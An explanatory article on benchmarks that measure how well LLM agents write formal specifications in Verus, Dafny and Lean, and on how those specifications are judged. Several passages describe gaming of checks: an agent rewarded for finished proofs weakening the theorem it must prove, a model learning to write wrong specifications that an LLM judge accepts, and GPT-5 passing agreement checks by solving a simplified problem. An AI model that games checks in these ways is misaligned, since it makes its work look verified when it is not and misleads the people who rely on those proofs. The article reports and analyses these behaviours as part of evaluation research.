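# Benchmarks for LLM agents that write formal specifications

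## What the agent is asked to write

A formal specification is a precise logical statement of which inputs a program may receive and which outputs are correct for them. It is mainly used with a verifier, a program that mechanically checks whether code meets its specification. If the check succeeds, the code meets the specification on every permitted input, including those nobody thought to test. But the verifier cannot check whether the specification matches what the user wanted, because the user has expressed that only in ordinary language, and often incompletely.

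A new kind of benchmark measures how well large language models (LLMs) write formal specifications. An agent, which is an LLM that can run commands and edit files over many steps, receives a programming problem in plain English, a file with empty specification functions, and a verifier. Hidden test cases then check whether the agent's specification accepts and rejects what it should. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Verus-SpecBench, a benchmark of 581 such tasks built from problems on the programming-contest site Codeforces. The agent works in an environment that is also called Verus-SpecGym. The strongest model tested solved 77.8% of the tasks.

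### Specifications, verifiers and solvers

A specification has two parts. The precondition defines the valid inputs, and the postcondition defines the correct outputs for each valid input. They work like a contract in which the caller promises a valid input and the programmer promises a correct output in return, but promises nothing about invalid inputs. In larger software, the contract can cover more than inputs and outputs. In *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with specifications in Python, preconditions can also constrain global variables, configuration settings or open files, and postconditions can limit which variables a function may change. Contest problems don't need these extra conditions, because a contest program reads its input, prints its output and stops.

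Verus is a verifier for the Rust programming language. A programmer writes a precondition after `requires` and a postcondition after `ensures` at the head of a function, and Verus generates the logical formulas that must hold for the function's body to meet this specification. It passes them to Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which automatically proves formulas over numbers, arrays and similar data. Z3 searches for values that would make a formula false, and the proof is complete if it can show that none exist. Otherwise Verus reports an error, sometimes because Z3 has returned "unknown". Formulas that begin with "for all" often cause this result because the solver cannot try every number and must choose which instances to use.

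*Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* (Crichton, 2026) works through the example of a bitset, which stores a set of small numbers as the bits of an array of a few 64-bit integers. The lookup function, `contains`, has two preconditions. The number to look up must be below the set's limit (`n < self.domain()`), and the bitset must be well-formed (`self.wf()`). `wf` is a specification function, written for use in specifications and proofs. Such functions can return numbers, but `wf` returns true or false. It returns true when the array has the right number of integers and every unused bit at the end is zero. The condition on unused bits is a "for all" statement, and Crichton had to mark part of it with a trigger, an annotation that guides the solver in choosing instances.

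In Verus, specification functions and ordinary Rust functions are in effect written in separate languages. A specification function can quantify over all integers, which no running program can do, and it normally cannot be run on a concrete input.

In Verus-SpecBench, the agent fills in two functions that specify a contest problem, but it does not have to solve the problem. `pre_spec` takes an input and returns true if the input is valid. `post_spec` takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is correct for that input.

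### Writing code, proving it, specifying it

Writing code, proving that code meets a given specification, and writing the specification are different tasks that are easy to confuse. Agarwal and colleagues use notation to separate them. The informal relation, R_I, is the set of all pairs (x, y) such that, according to the problem statement, x is a valid input and y is a correct output for x. It is a relation rather than a function because an input may have several correct outputs. Its domain, dom(R_I), is the set of valid inputs.

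Code generation asks for a program p that produces a correct output for every valid input:

for all x ∈ dom(R_I): (x, p(x)) ∈ R_I

Nobody has written down all of R_I, so code-generation benchmarks run p on a finite list of inputs with known answers. A program can pass all of these tests and still fail on an input that isn't on the list.

Now let R_F be the formal relation, the set of pairs that a formal specification accepts. A proof of correctness establishes a formula of the same shape:

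for all x ∈ dom(R_F): (x, p(x)) ∈ R_F

A verifier can confirm this for all inputs at once. The price is that R_I has dropped out.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) sets LLMs the proof task on 12,504 formal specifications. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for producing code with a proof from a formal specification. One task asks for a function that adds two binary numbers, each given as a list of digits. The precondition requires every digit to be 0 or 1. The postcondition requires the result to be a list of the same kind, with a value equal to the sum of the two input values. The model writes the body of the function, and the verifier checks it against the specification.

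Off-the-shelf models from September 2025 succeeded on 44% of the tasks in Verus, 82% in Dafny and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Lean are also languages for machine-checked proof. These figures are more than a year old. Adding a plain-English description of the problem made no significant difference to the success rate, and this side result is less dated. It fits the formula, which does not use the description.

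Writing the specification means producing an R_F that equals R_I, a task Agarwal and colleagues call specification autoformalization. The task involves no program and provides much less feedback than proof writing. A bad proof produces an error message, but a well-formed specification of the wrong problem may not, because it contains no logical error.

Agarwal and colleagues found that agents often fail to specify problems they can already solve in code. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models and found specifications substantially harder to generate than programs. A likely reason is that a program needs to produce only one correct output for each input, while a specification has to distinguish all correct outputs from incorrect ones and valid inputs from invalid ones.

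### Sound and complete

A specification is sound if R_F ⊆ R_I, meaning it accepts nothing it should reject, and complete if R_I ⊆ R_F, meaning it accepts everything it should. A faithful specification is both, so R_F = R_I. An unsound specification is too weak, and an incomplete one is too strong.

Agarwal and colleagues apply both tests to the precondition and to the postcondition, so there are four possible errors. In the table, dom(R_F) is the set of inputs that `pre_spec` accepts.

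| Error | Condition that fails | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound precondition (too weak) | dom(R_F) ⊆ dom(R_I) | an invalid input that `pre_spec` accepts |
| Incomplete precondition (too strong) | dom(R_I) ⊆ dom(R_F) | a valid input that `pre_spec` rejects |
| Unsound postcondition (too weak) | for valid x, if (x, y) ∈ R_F then (x, y) ∈ R_I | an incorrect output that `post_spec` accepts |
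| Incomplete postcondition (too strong) | for valid x, if (x, y) ∈ R_I then (x, y) ∈ R_F | a correct output that `post_spec` rejects |

The conditions on the postcondition apply only to valid inputs, so it does not matter what `post_spec` returns for an invalid one. The right-hand column also gives the benchmark its four types of test cases: valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and incorrect outputs. One failed case shows that a specification is unfaithful, provided the case is labeled correctly. Passing every case is weaker evidence that the specification is faithful, because the test cases are only a sample of R_I.

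Papers use these words differently. Chen and colleagues call a specification "correct" if it accepts valid behaviour and "complete" if it rejects invalid behaviour, so their completeness is what Agarwal and colleagues call soundness. Bursuc and colleagues use "incomplete" in a similar way, to describe some human-written specifications so loose that trivial programs satisfied them. This usage is natural because a specification that is complete in that sense leaves out no requirement. Logicians also call a verifier sound when it never certifies a false statement, which is a property of the tool rather than of a specification. From here on, "sound" and "complete" describe specifications and have the meanings that Agarwal and colleagues give them, even where a paper uses other words.

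### Four wrong specifications of one problem

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the errors with a problem much simpler than those in the benchmark. The input is a sorted array of n integers, with n between 1 and 200,000, and an integer k. The output is the leftmost position at which k occurs, counting from zero, or -1 if k does not occur. In Verus syntax, without the trigger annotations, a faithful specification could look like this:

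```
spec fn pre_spec(in1: In1) -> bool {
    1 <= in1.n <= 200000
    && in1.arr.len() == in1.n
    && forall |i: int, j: int|
         0 <= i < j < in1.n ==> in1.arr[i] <= in1.arr[j]
}

spec fn post_spec(in1: In1, out: Out) -> bool {
    let absent = forall |i: int| 0 <= i < in1.n ==> in1.arr[i] != in1.k;
    (absent && out.pos == -1)
    || (0 <= out.pos < in1.n
        && in1.arr[out.pos as int] == in1.k
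        && forall |i: int| 0 <= i < out.pos ==> in1.arr[i] != in1.k)
}
```

Here `forall` means "for all", `==>` means "implies" and `||` means "or". The last condition of `post_spec` formalizes "leftmost" by requiring that no earlier position holds k. Each of the four wrong specifications has one error, and one test case catches it.

| Wrong specification | Test case | What happens |
|---|---|---|
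| `pre_spec` requires a strictly increasing array | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20, a valid input | rejects it: incomplete precondition |
| `pre_spec` checks only that the array has length n | [3, 2, 3], k = 2, an invalid input | accepts it: unsound precondition |
| `post_spec` accepts only positions in the array, never -1 | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 24, output -1, which is correct | rejects it: incomplete postcondition |
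| `post_spec` accepts any position that holds k | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20, output 3, which is incorrect | accepts it: unsound postcondition |

A competent person in a hurry could make any of these mistakes. For instance, "sorted" can mean strictly increasing, and the main clue that the array may contain repeats is the word "leftmost", which would be pointless without them. A test suite with only valid inputs and correct outputs would never expose the length-only precondition or the any-position postcondition, because both accept everything they should.

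An ordinary binary search, which looks at the middle element and returns as soon as it finds k, satisfies the postcondition that accepts any position holding k. The verifier therefore certifies this program, even though it returns 2 on [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with k = 20, where the correct answer is 1.

The postcondition that never accepts -1 makes correct code fail verification instead, because no output satisfies it when k = 24.

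With the length-only precondition, the program has to work on unsorted arrays too. Consider a correct leftmost binary search, which keeps halving the range until it reaches the first element not below k. On [3, 2, 3] with k = 2, it checks the middle element, which is 2, moves left, finds a 3 at position 0 and returns -1, although 2 is at position 1. The program is correct on every input the problem allows, but it still fails to verify against a faithful postcondition. A programmer could write a verifiable program that scans the array from left to right, but it would take up to 200,000 steps where binary search needs about 18.

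The precondition that the array is strictly increasing excludes valid inputs with repeated elements, so the specification guarantees nothing about them. Without repeats, k has at most one position, so the binary search that returns whichever match it finds first will verify even against a faithful postcondition. On the array with three 20s, it still returns 2.

Agarwal and colleagues make the usual association of unsoundness with wrong code that verifies and incompleteness with correct code that does not. This is right for postconditions but reversed for preconditions, because a stronger precondition requires the code to handle fewer inputs. If no input satisfies the precondition, every program verifies, but the specification is still sound because R_F is empty. Such a specification is useless.

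The same problem occurs in mathematics. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) takes an example from the paper on FaithformBench, a benchmark for translating mathematics into formal statements. A translation tool received a deliberately false step, which said that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool's formal version restricted x to the natural numbers. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9, so the hypothesis is never true and any conclusion follows from it, including the wrong value 51.

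For people who rely on verified code, postconditions that are too weak and preconditions that are too strong are the more dangerous errors, because they cause no visible failure. The opposite errors tend to stop a proof, which prompts someone to investigate. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem it is supposed to prove. It can do this by weakening the postcondition or strengthening the precondition.

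### The falling cost of proofs

This used to matter little for most software, because proofs took too much work to attempt. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C whose machine-checked proof of correctness took years of expert work.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a team at the AI company, working with the formal-methods company Theorem, used the model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The work took a few weeks. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*).

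The team based the specifications on existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that already had such tests for them, and the team restated the tests' expected outcomes as logical properties. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB in a modelled computing environment.

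That is useful but narrow. A decompression library that returned the wrong bytes without reporting an error would still satisfy it, unless the fuzz test checked the bytes. To prove that the library decompresses correctly, someone would first have to specify what correct decompression is.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026), published by Google DeepMind in November 2026, needed specifications of that fuller kind to prove several security guarantees for machine code from the reference implementation of the messaging app Signal. One of them was forward secrecy, which means roughly that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that everyone has to take on trust, namely the specifications and a formal description of how the processor executes its instructions.

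A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, confirmed it against the approved version. There are about 250 lines of checked proof for every trusted line, but the checking cannot catch mistakes in the trusted lines. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the verified binary handled one-to-one sessions and messaging but did not include the whole library.

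The size of a proof is a poor guide to how hard its specification is to check. In September 2026 Claude produced a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The theorem itself fits on one line: no positive integers a, b, c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n > 2. A mathematician can compare that line with its formal version in a few minutes. Less famous statements are easier to get wrong. Among the 722 AI-written mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem their paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

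Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to writing specifications, modelling and choosing assumptions. They write for Runtime Verification, a verification company with a commercial interest in that conclusion. But Crichton's small bitset project is consistent with it, since AI generated most of the proof text and Crichton wrote the specifications largely by hand.

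## Choosing the standard a specification is judged against

Benchmarks cannot compare the agent's specification with the informal relation R_I directly, so they compare it with a substitute. The substitute can be a program that solves the problem, the agent's own program, an expert's specification, the judgment of an LLM given the problem, or a list of test cases. These standards differ widely in cost, and all of them sometimes lead to wrong verdicts.

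### Conformance of a correct program

In the simplest check, the benchmark supplies a program that solves the problem, and the verifier tries to prove that this program meets the agent's specification.

Suppose the agent submits this postcondition for the search problem in the previous section:

```
spec fn post_spec(in1: In1, out: Out) -> bool { true }
```

The verifier accepts the leftmost binary search immediately. It would also accept a program that returns 7 for every array, because the postcondition is true whatever the program returns. Every program that finishes without an error meets this specification, so a correct program meeting it is no evidence that the specification is good.

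A model can write a specification that is too weak to rule out wrong answers, even when its code is correct. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from its benchmark of contest problems in Rust and Verus. The problem asked for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, and the model had to write the specification, the code and the proof. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct binary search and proved it against a postcondition that required only that the answer have two entries, so [-1000, 12] would also have satisfied it. Verus accepted the program, and the program passed all its tests.

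Conformance still catches some errors, because a correct program cannot meet a postcondition that rejects its output. Xie and colleagues use this to check the expert specifications in their benchmark. Each comes with a program that the contest site accepted and a Verus proof that the program meets the specification. If every input has exactly one correct output, the proof shows that the postcondition is complete for all inputs that the precondition accepts. If several outputs are correct, the postcondition could still reject all of them except the one this program prints. The proof also doesn't rule out a precondition that is too strong.

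### Agreement between code and specification

An always-true postcondition fails once the verifier also checks the opposite direction. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) built *VeriEquivBench*, a benchmark of 2,389 Dafny problems, around this idea. They converted 2,174 of the problems from the practice site LeetCode, and an LLM composed the other 215 from random combinations of topic tags.

The model writes both the code and the specification. The verifier first checks that the code meets the specification. It then takes an arbitrary output that satisfies the specification and tries to prove that this output equals the code's output. The paper's example is a function that returns the larger of two integers a and b, with the postcondition `max >= a`. For a = 1 and b = 5, the code returns 5, but the specification also allows 1 or 1,000, so the second proof fails and the specification gets no credit.

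This check doesn't need an expert to write a specification, so the benchmark is easy to expand. Zeng and colleagues also point out that the check has no false positives in the sense that if both proofs succeed, the code and the specification match.

A program and its specification can match each other and still be wrong about the problem. For the search problem, an agent could write a program that always returns -1 and a postcondition that requires -1, and both proofs would succeed. In the experiments, GPT-5 produced matching pairs for 2.65% of the LLM-composed problems, the highest rate among three proprietary models with four attempts each, but often by solving a simplified version of the problem. The benchmark therefore adds a second step, in which one LLM translates the specification back into English and another compares the translation with the original problem. The best model overall,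 Claude Sonnet 4, solved none of the problems under both steps, although it solved 75.81% of CloverBench, an older and much easier Dafny set. These results are for models from 2025.

The second proof also causes wrong rejections. It fails if the specification allows any output other than the one the code computes for a given input. Many contest problems include the instruction "if there are multiple answers, print any of them", and a faithful specification has to allow every correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues found that 489 of the 581 problems in Verus-SpecBench have a unique correct output for every input. This standard would be unsuitable for the other 92 (16%).

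### Equivalence to a reference specification

An expert can instead write a reference specification before the agent writes its own. Whether the two are equivalent is then a purely logical question, which a proof can settle for all inputs.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies this standard in its strictest form. It adapts 161 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, to Lean. The model first writes a specification from the English description, without seeing the reference specification. It must then prove in Lean that the two are logically equivalent. In a second stage, the model must write a program and prove that it meets the reference specification.

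The experts deliberately wrote reference specifications that can't be run as programs. If a specification of the Fibonacci numbers said that the result for n is the sum of the results for n − 1 and n − 2, a model could copy this rule into its program. The experts used quantifiers and inductive definitions to avoid this. This makes the programming stage more meaningful but the equivalence proofs harder. Thakur and colleagues found that the equivalence proofs were consistently longer than the proofs about programs.

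The best configuration proved equivalence for 3 of the 161 problems (1.9%), and no configuration completed both stages on more than one problem. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are all now old. A failed proof does not show that two specifications differ. The model may have written a bad specification, or it may have written a good one and failed to prove the equivalence.

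*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses references more leniently in a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, 108 translated from existing Dafny problems and 81 adapted from university students' submissions. Let P be the reference precondition and P̂ the model's. The evaluation checks P ⇒ P̂ and P̂ ⇒ P separately, and does the same for postconditions. An LLM-based prover attempts each check. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), the prover rarely succeeds, and the evaluation then falls back on test cases, some of them randomly generated. The median task has 5 test cases that a specification should accept and 12 that it should reject.

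Ye and colleagues call a precondition "sound" if it accepts every valid input, which is called "complete" here. For postconditions, the two usages agree.

The best model, o4-mini, wrote sound and complete specifications for 51.0% of the tasks in one attempt. Thakur and colleagues tested the same model, and nothing they tried exceeded 1.9%. The problems differ, but both sets consist largely of short exercises, so most of the gap probably comes from the requirement to produce a proof.

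VeriContest judges preconditions with proofs and postconditions with test cases. It had 946 problems when it appeared in May 2026 and now has 1,006, with 722 from LeetCode and 284 from Codeforces. To judge a precondition, GPT-5.5 tries to prove that it and the reference imply each other, with up to five rounds of repair, and Verus checks the proofs. Xie and colleagues considered current LLMs too unreliable to do the same for postconditions, so a tool called Post2Exe instead translates the postcondition into an ordinary Rust program, which must accept the correct outputs in the test suite and reject the incorrect ones. The median problem has about 270 correct cases and 2,610 incorrect ones. Most of the incorrect cases come from deliberately broken versions of a correct program or from small changes to its output. If a proof or a translation fails, human experts compare the specification with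 the reference by hand.

GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for 57.16% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.7 for 27.24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 22.56%. The models date from spring 2026, and each had one attempt without access to Verus. Syntax errors caused 72.3% of GPT-5.5's failures, so only about 12% of its specifications were well-formed but wrong. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of Verus-SpecBench, where it could run the verifier and correct its mistakes.

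GPT-5.5 scored 48.31% on the earlier version of VeriContest, according to Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. The 60 additional problems cannot explain the whole increase, because solving all of them would have raised the score only to about 51%.

The risk of failed proofs is a weaker objection to judging against reference specifications than it was in 2025. Serbanuta and colleagues translated VeriContest's programs and specifications into Lean and had Claude Opus 5.5 prove that the programs meet the specifications. It proved all 1,325 theorems, at a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes each. GPT-5.5 had produced proofs for only 13.82% of the problems, in a single attempt with Verus. The new proofs are about programs, and nobody has shown that proving two specifications equivalent is as cheap. If it is, one equivalence proof for every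 problem in CLEVER would cost about $200 in total.

### Errors in the references

Reference specifications take more work. CLEVER's annotators needed 25 minutes on average to write one and another 15 minutes to review it, which adds up to about 107 hours for 161 short exercises. VeriContest reduced the work by letting a coding agent draft most of the specifications, code and proofs. Expert review then took about seven minutes per problem.

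The bigger difficulty is that the experts who write reference specifications make mistakes too. If the reference is unfaithful, an agent's specification that is provably equivalent to it is also unfaithful.

Zeng and colleagues examined 50 expert-written examples from DafnySynthesis, an earlier Dafny benchmark. Previous reviewers had reported that 10% of them lacked a correct reference specification. The check for agreement between code and specification found nine more with errors or ambiguities, for a total of 14, and Zeng and colleagues could repair only eight. VERINA takes 49 of its tasks from the same collection, although Ye and colleagues revised each one as they translated it.

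Some of these faults are debatable. For a method that swaps the first and last elements of an array, Zeng and colleagues add a postcondition that the array's length stays the same. A Dafny array's length can never change, so the addition seems to help the automatic check more than it corrects the specification.

In VeriContest's own quality control, reviewers and tests found clearer errors in 132 reference specifications, or 13.1% of the benchmark. One was for a problem about using up a supply of tomato and cheese slices by making two kinds of burger. The program returns two numbers if this is possible and an empty list if it is not. The original specification required only that a solution exist if the answer has two entries, so it allowed an empty list even for solvable inputs. The corrected version requires two entries exactly when a solution exists.

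Running postconditions on incorrect outputs exposed 60 of the 132 errors, and human review found the other 72. But human review is inexact. Two experts initially agreed on about 86.2% of the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe could not translate.

The most extensive evidence comes from an audit of CLEVER by Sosso and colleagues, who gave the whole benchmark to three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. When an agent could not prove its specification equivalent to the reference, it had to explain why, with an argument or a counterexample. The researchers concluded that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding and are now correcting the benchmark.

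Another 13 problems had descriptions with more than one defensible reading. Only one reading can be proved equivalent to the reference, so an agent that chooses another fails. To see whether agents could work around this, Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for up to four readings of each of the 105 problems on which it had not yet succeeded under detailed instructions. Claude wrote 290 specifications, but only 15 matched a reference, covering 11 problems. When the readings differed, Claude's specifications were mostly stricter than the reference and GPT-5.4's were mostly looser. An equivalence score therefore partly measures whether the model shares the annotators' habits.

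The choice of standard had a large effect on scores. Under the detailed instructions, Claude wrote a defensible specification for 157 of the 161 problems but could prove only 56 equivalent to the reference. The first number is less reliable because it depends on the agent's own assessment, which Sosso and colleagues checked for obvious errors. The audit found no fault in the reference or its helper definitions for 80 problems, and at least one of the three agents succeeded on 68 of those.

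Faulty references also cause wrong acceptances. The agents proved equivalence on five problems outside those 80, so their specifications matched references that the audit considered faulty. When no program can satisfy the reference, any other unsatisfiable specification is equivalent to it, and the equivalence is easy to prove.

### The verdict of an LLM judge

An LLM judge checks whether the specification matches the problem. It needs no reference or proof, and it can in principle accept several readings. VeriEquivBench uses one in its second step. VerifyThisBench, a set of 154 verification tasks in several languages, also relies on one, as Agarwal and colleagues note.

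Agarwal and colleagues tested this approach on Verus-SpecBench by asking GPT-5.3-Codex to judge specifications that the same model had written. For each problem, the judge received the problem statement, a few of the original Codeforces tests with their Verus versions, and the specification, which it had to classify as correct or incorrect. The experiment covered 527 of the 581 problems, leaving out 54 whose specifications did not compile. Of the 527 specifications, 336 passed the hidden test cases and 191 failed.

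| | Passed every test case | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Judge said correct | 310 | 49 |
| Judge said incorrect | 26 | 142 |
| Total | 336 | 191 |

The judge accepted 49 of the 191 specifications that failed a test (25.7%) and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed (7.7%). It agreed with the tests in 86% of cases.

These errors partly cancel out in the overall score. If specifications that did not compile are counted as failures, the judge would have given the model 61.8%, compared with 57.8% from the tests. The judge might be good enough for a rough comparison of models, but it would be much less suitable as a training signal, because a model rewarded by the judge could learn to write the kinds of wrong specification that the judge accepts.

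Each of the 49 specifications gives the wrong answer on at least one concrete test case. The 26 are harder to interpret, because the judge may have been wrong about them or may have correctly flagged errors that the tests missed. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how many of the 26 fall into each group.

The experiment also used only one judge, the same model that wrote the specifications. A model that misreads a problem while writing may well misread it again while judging, so a judge from another company might have caught more of the errors. The paper doesn't compare judges, though, so it's also possible that another judge would have caught fewer. With 191 wrong specifications, sampling error alone means the share this judge would miss could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 32%.

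GPT-5.3-Codex is from early 2026, and several stronger generations of models have appeared since, so 25.7% should not be read as the error rate of a current judge. The CLEVER audit gives some reason to expect better results from judges that can use tools. Its agents could work in Lean and had to support their objections, and the benchmark's authors accepted every fault they reported. This shows that the reported faults were convincing, but not how many faults the agents missed, and missed faults are the errors that matter most in the Verus-SpecBench experiment.

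### Behaviour on test cases

Verus-SpecBench judges specifications against test cases. The main advantage of this standard is that every rejection comes with a specific input, and usually an output, that a person can compare with the problem statement. Two specifications written in different styles also get the same verdict if they give the same answers.

Thakur and colleagues excluded tests from CLEVER's main score because tests cover only part of a program's possible behaviour. Checks of CLEVER's own references support this concern. Other researchers checked them with automatically generated tests and flagged 18 as defective, but the agents found 80 in the later audit.

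Tests also need a way to run the specification, which is harder to provide for harder problems. Post2Exe could not translate the postconditions of 5.3% of VeriContest's easy LeetCode problems and 18.0% of the hard ones. Serbanuta and colleagues had the same difficulty when they checked whether their translated specifications still matched the originals. Test suites were enough to check 658 of the 1,007 specifications. For nearly all the rest, the team relied on reviews by an AI agent, which covered only a sample in some groups.

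Tests are still attractive for contest problems because Codeforces already has many cases with known answers, including invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Most other software has no such archive, so building a benchmark for it would require paying someone to label examples or write references, or accepting a judge's verdict.

| Standard | Cost per task | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects | Scalability |
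|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct program meets the specification | One correct program and one proof | Postconditions that are too weak, preconditions that are too strong | Faithful specifications if the proof fails | Good, but too weak to use alone |
| The agent's code and specification agree | Two automatic proofs, no expert work | Code and specification that share a mistake | Problems with several correct outputs, failed proofs | Very good: 2,389 tasks in VeriEquivBench |
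| Proved equivalence to a reference | About 40 minutes of expert work in CLEVER, plus a proof | Specifications that repeat the reference's errors | Other defensible readings, correct specifications when the reference is wrong, failed proofs | Limited by expert time: 161 tasks in CLEVER |
| LLM judge | One model call | Subtle errors: 49 of 191 in the Verus-SpecBench experiment | Some faithful specifications: at most 26 of 336 there | Almost unlimited |
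| Test cases | Little if labelled cases already exist, otherwise substantial | Errors that no test case exposes | Faithful specifications if a case has the wrong label or the tool cannot run them | Good where an archive exists: 581 tasks in Verus-SpecBench |

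## Turning contest problems into files an agent can fill in

Agarwal and colleagues built a largely automatic pipeline to turn Codeforces problems into tasks for Verus-SpecBench. It takes a problem's web page and the text files behind it and produces a Rust file with two empty functions for the agent to fill in. The pipeline started with about 10,000 problems, from all Codeforces contests up to December 2025, and ended with 581.

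### From 10,000 problems to 581

Most of the benchmark's invalid inputs and incorrect outputs come from Codeforces hacks, which are inputs that one competitor submits to break another's program. Hacks are needed because the site's official tests contain only valid inputs and correct outputs. Agarwal and colleagues kept a problem only if it had at least five test cases of each of the four types, which they call "buckets".

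| Filter | What it removes | What goes largely untested |
|---|---|---|
| No floating point, because Verus did not support reasoning about it | Problems with real-number arithmetic | Error tolerances, probabilities, much of geometry |
| Hacks available | Problems from before Codeforces had hacking | Little, apart from older styles of problem |
| Complete text | Test cases that Codeforces cuts short for display | Very large inputs |
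| Five cases per bucket | Problems with few recorded invalid inputs or incorrect outputs | Problems that few people solved or that nobody got wrong |
| Successful conversion | Problems for which no working parser emerged | Irregular text formats |

From the problems that survived, Agarwal and colleagues sampled 581, balancing difficulty and topic. They do not report how many problems each filter removed.

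The ban on floating point still allows some problems about fractions. Problem 1027C asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. This ratio is often not an integer, but the stick lengths are, so a specification can compare two ratios without dividing. For a rectangle with sides a and b, the ratio is 4(a + b)²/(ab), which is no larger than the ratio for sides c and d exactly when (a + b)²·cd ≤ (c + d)²·ab. The filter excludes problems whose answer is a real number, because the specification would have to define how much error is acceptable.

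Dropping the test cases that Codeforces has shortened can remove a problem's largest inputs. If a problem allows 300,000 numbers of up to ten digits, its largest inputs are about three megabytes of text, and Codeforces is likely to shorten them. A precondition that wrongly allowed only 200,000 numbers would then have a good chance of passing every remaining test.

The five-case rule favours problems that many people solved and many others got wrong. A hack needs a submitted program to attack, so a problem that only a few experts can solve gets few hacks. The contest's rules also affect how many hacks a problem gets. In one of the site's Educational Rounds, participants had 12 hours after the contest to hack any solution, and they could copy it and test it locally (awoo, 2024). Problems from such rounds probably pass the filter more often.

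This may help to explain why the benchmark leans towards easy problems, because balancing the final sample could not restore hard problems that earlier steps had removed. Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as competitors. The 581 problems range from 800 to 2700, but the median is 1200 and most lie between 900 and 1499.

VeriContest dropped different problems because it needed a reference program and a proof for each one. Xie and colleagues screened 3,654 problems and excluded 2,294, mostly because they required unsupported features or complex data structures. They attempted the remaining 1,360 and gave up on 354 when neither the coding agent nor a human expert could complete the verification in time. In 45% of those failures, the obstacle was proving that a greedy or dynamic-programming algorithm finds the best answer.

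Verus-SpecBench can include such problems because it does not require anyone to prove an algorithm correct. Proving that a program always finds the best answer can be very hard even when it is easy to state that no better answer exists. Prover models have since improved enough that VeriContest's proof filter might now remove far fewer problems, although their successes so far are on problems that had already passed the filter.

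VeriContest originally left 61 problems with several correct answers out of its main set because checking their outputs required a special judge, as Serbanuta and colleagues note. Verus-SpecBench keeps such problems because Codeforces has already run its own checker on the recorded outputs.

### From text to typed values

A Codeforces test is a text file. For the search problem from the first section, one valid input looks like this:

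```
5
10 20 20 20 30
20
```

`pre_spec` takes a value of the type `In1` rather than text, so the evaluator needs the same data in this form:

```
ExecIn1 { n: 5, arr: vec![10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k: 20 }
```

Typed values let the agent concentrate on the meaning of the problem. Verus has strings, so a specification could in principle work on the raw characters, but the agent would have to define decimal notation and line breaks before it could specify that an array is sorted.

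Each problem therefore needs a parser, a program R that turns a test t into a typed value R(t). Agarwal and colleagues had a construction agent, GPT-5.3-Codex running in the SWE-agent framework, write the parsers and choose the types. They later tested the same model on the finished benchmark, where it might have benefited from having chosen the types. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 percentage points higher.

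A faulty parser can make a wrong specification pass or a faithful one fail. Suppose the parser for the search problem drops repeated numbers and adjusts the length to match. The input above becomes `n: 3, arr: [10, 20, 30], k: 20`. The wrong precondition that requires a strictly increasing array now accepts this input, so it passes the test that should have exposed the mistake. If k is instead 30, the correct output for the original array is 4, but the shortened array has no position 4. The faithful `post_spec` therefore rejects the output, and the evaluator counts this as an error.

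To catch such faults, the construction agent also writes a printer P, which turns typed values back into text. The pipeline accepts the pair only if

P(R(t)) = t

for every retained test t, byte for byte. For test cases that include an output, the same must hold for the output text. The parser that drops repeats fails because the printer receives only 10, 20 and 30 and cannot know that 20 occurred three times.

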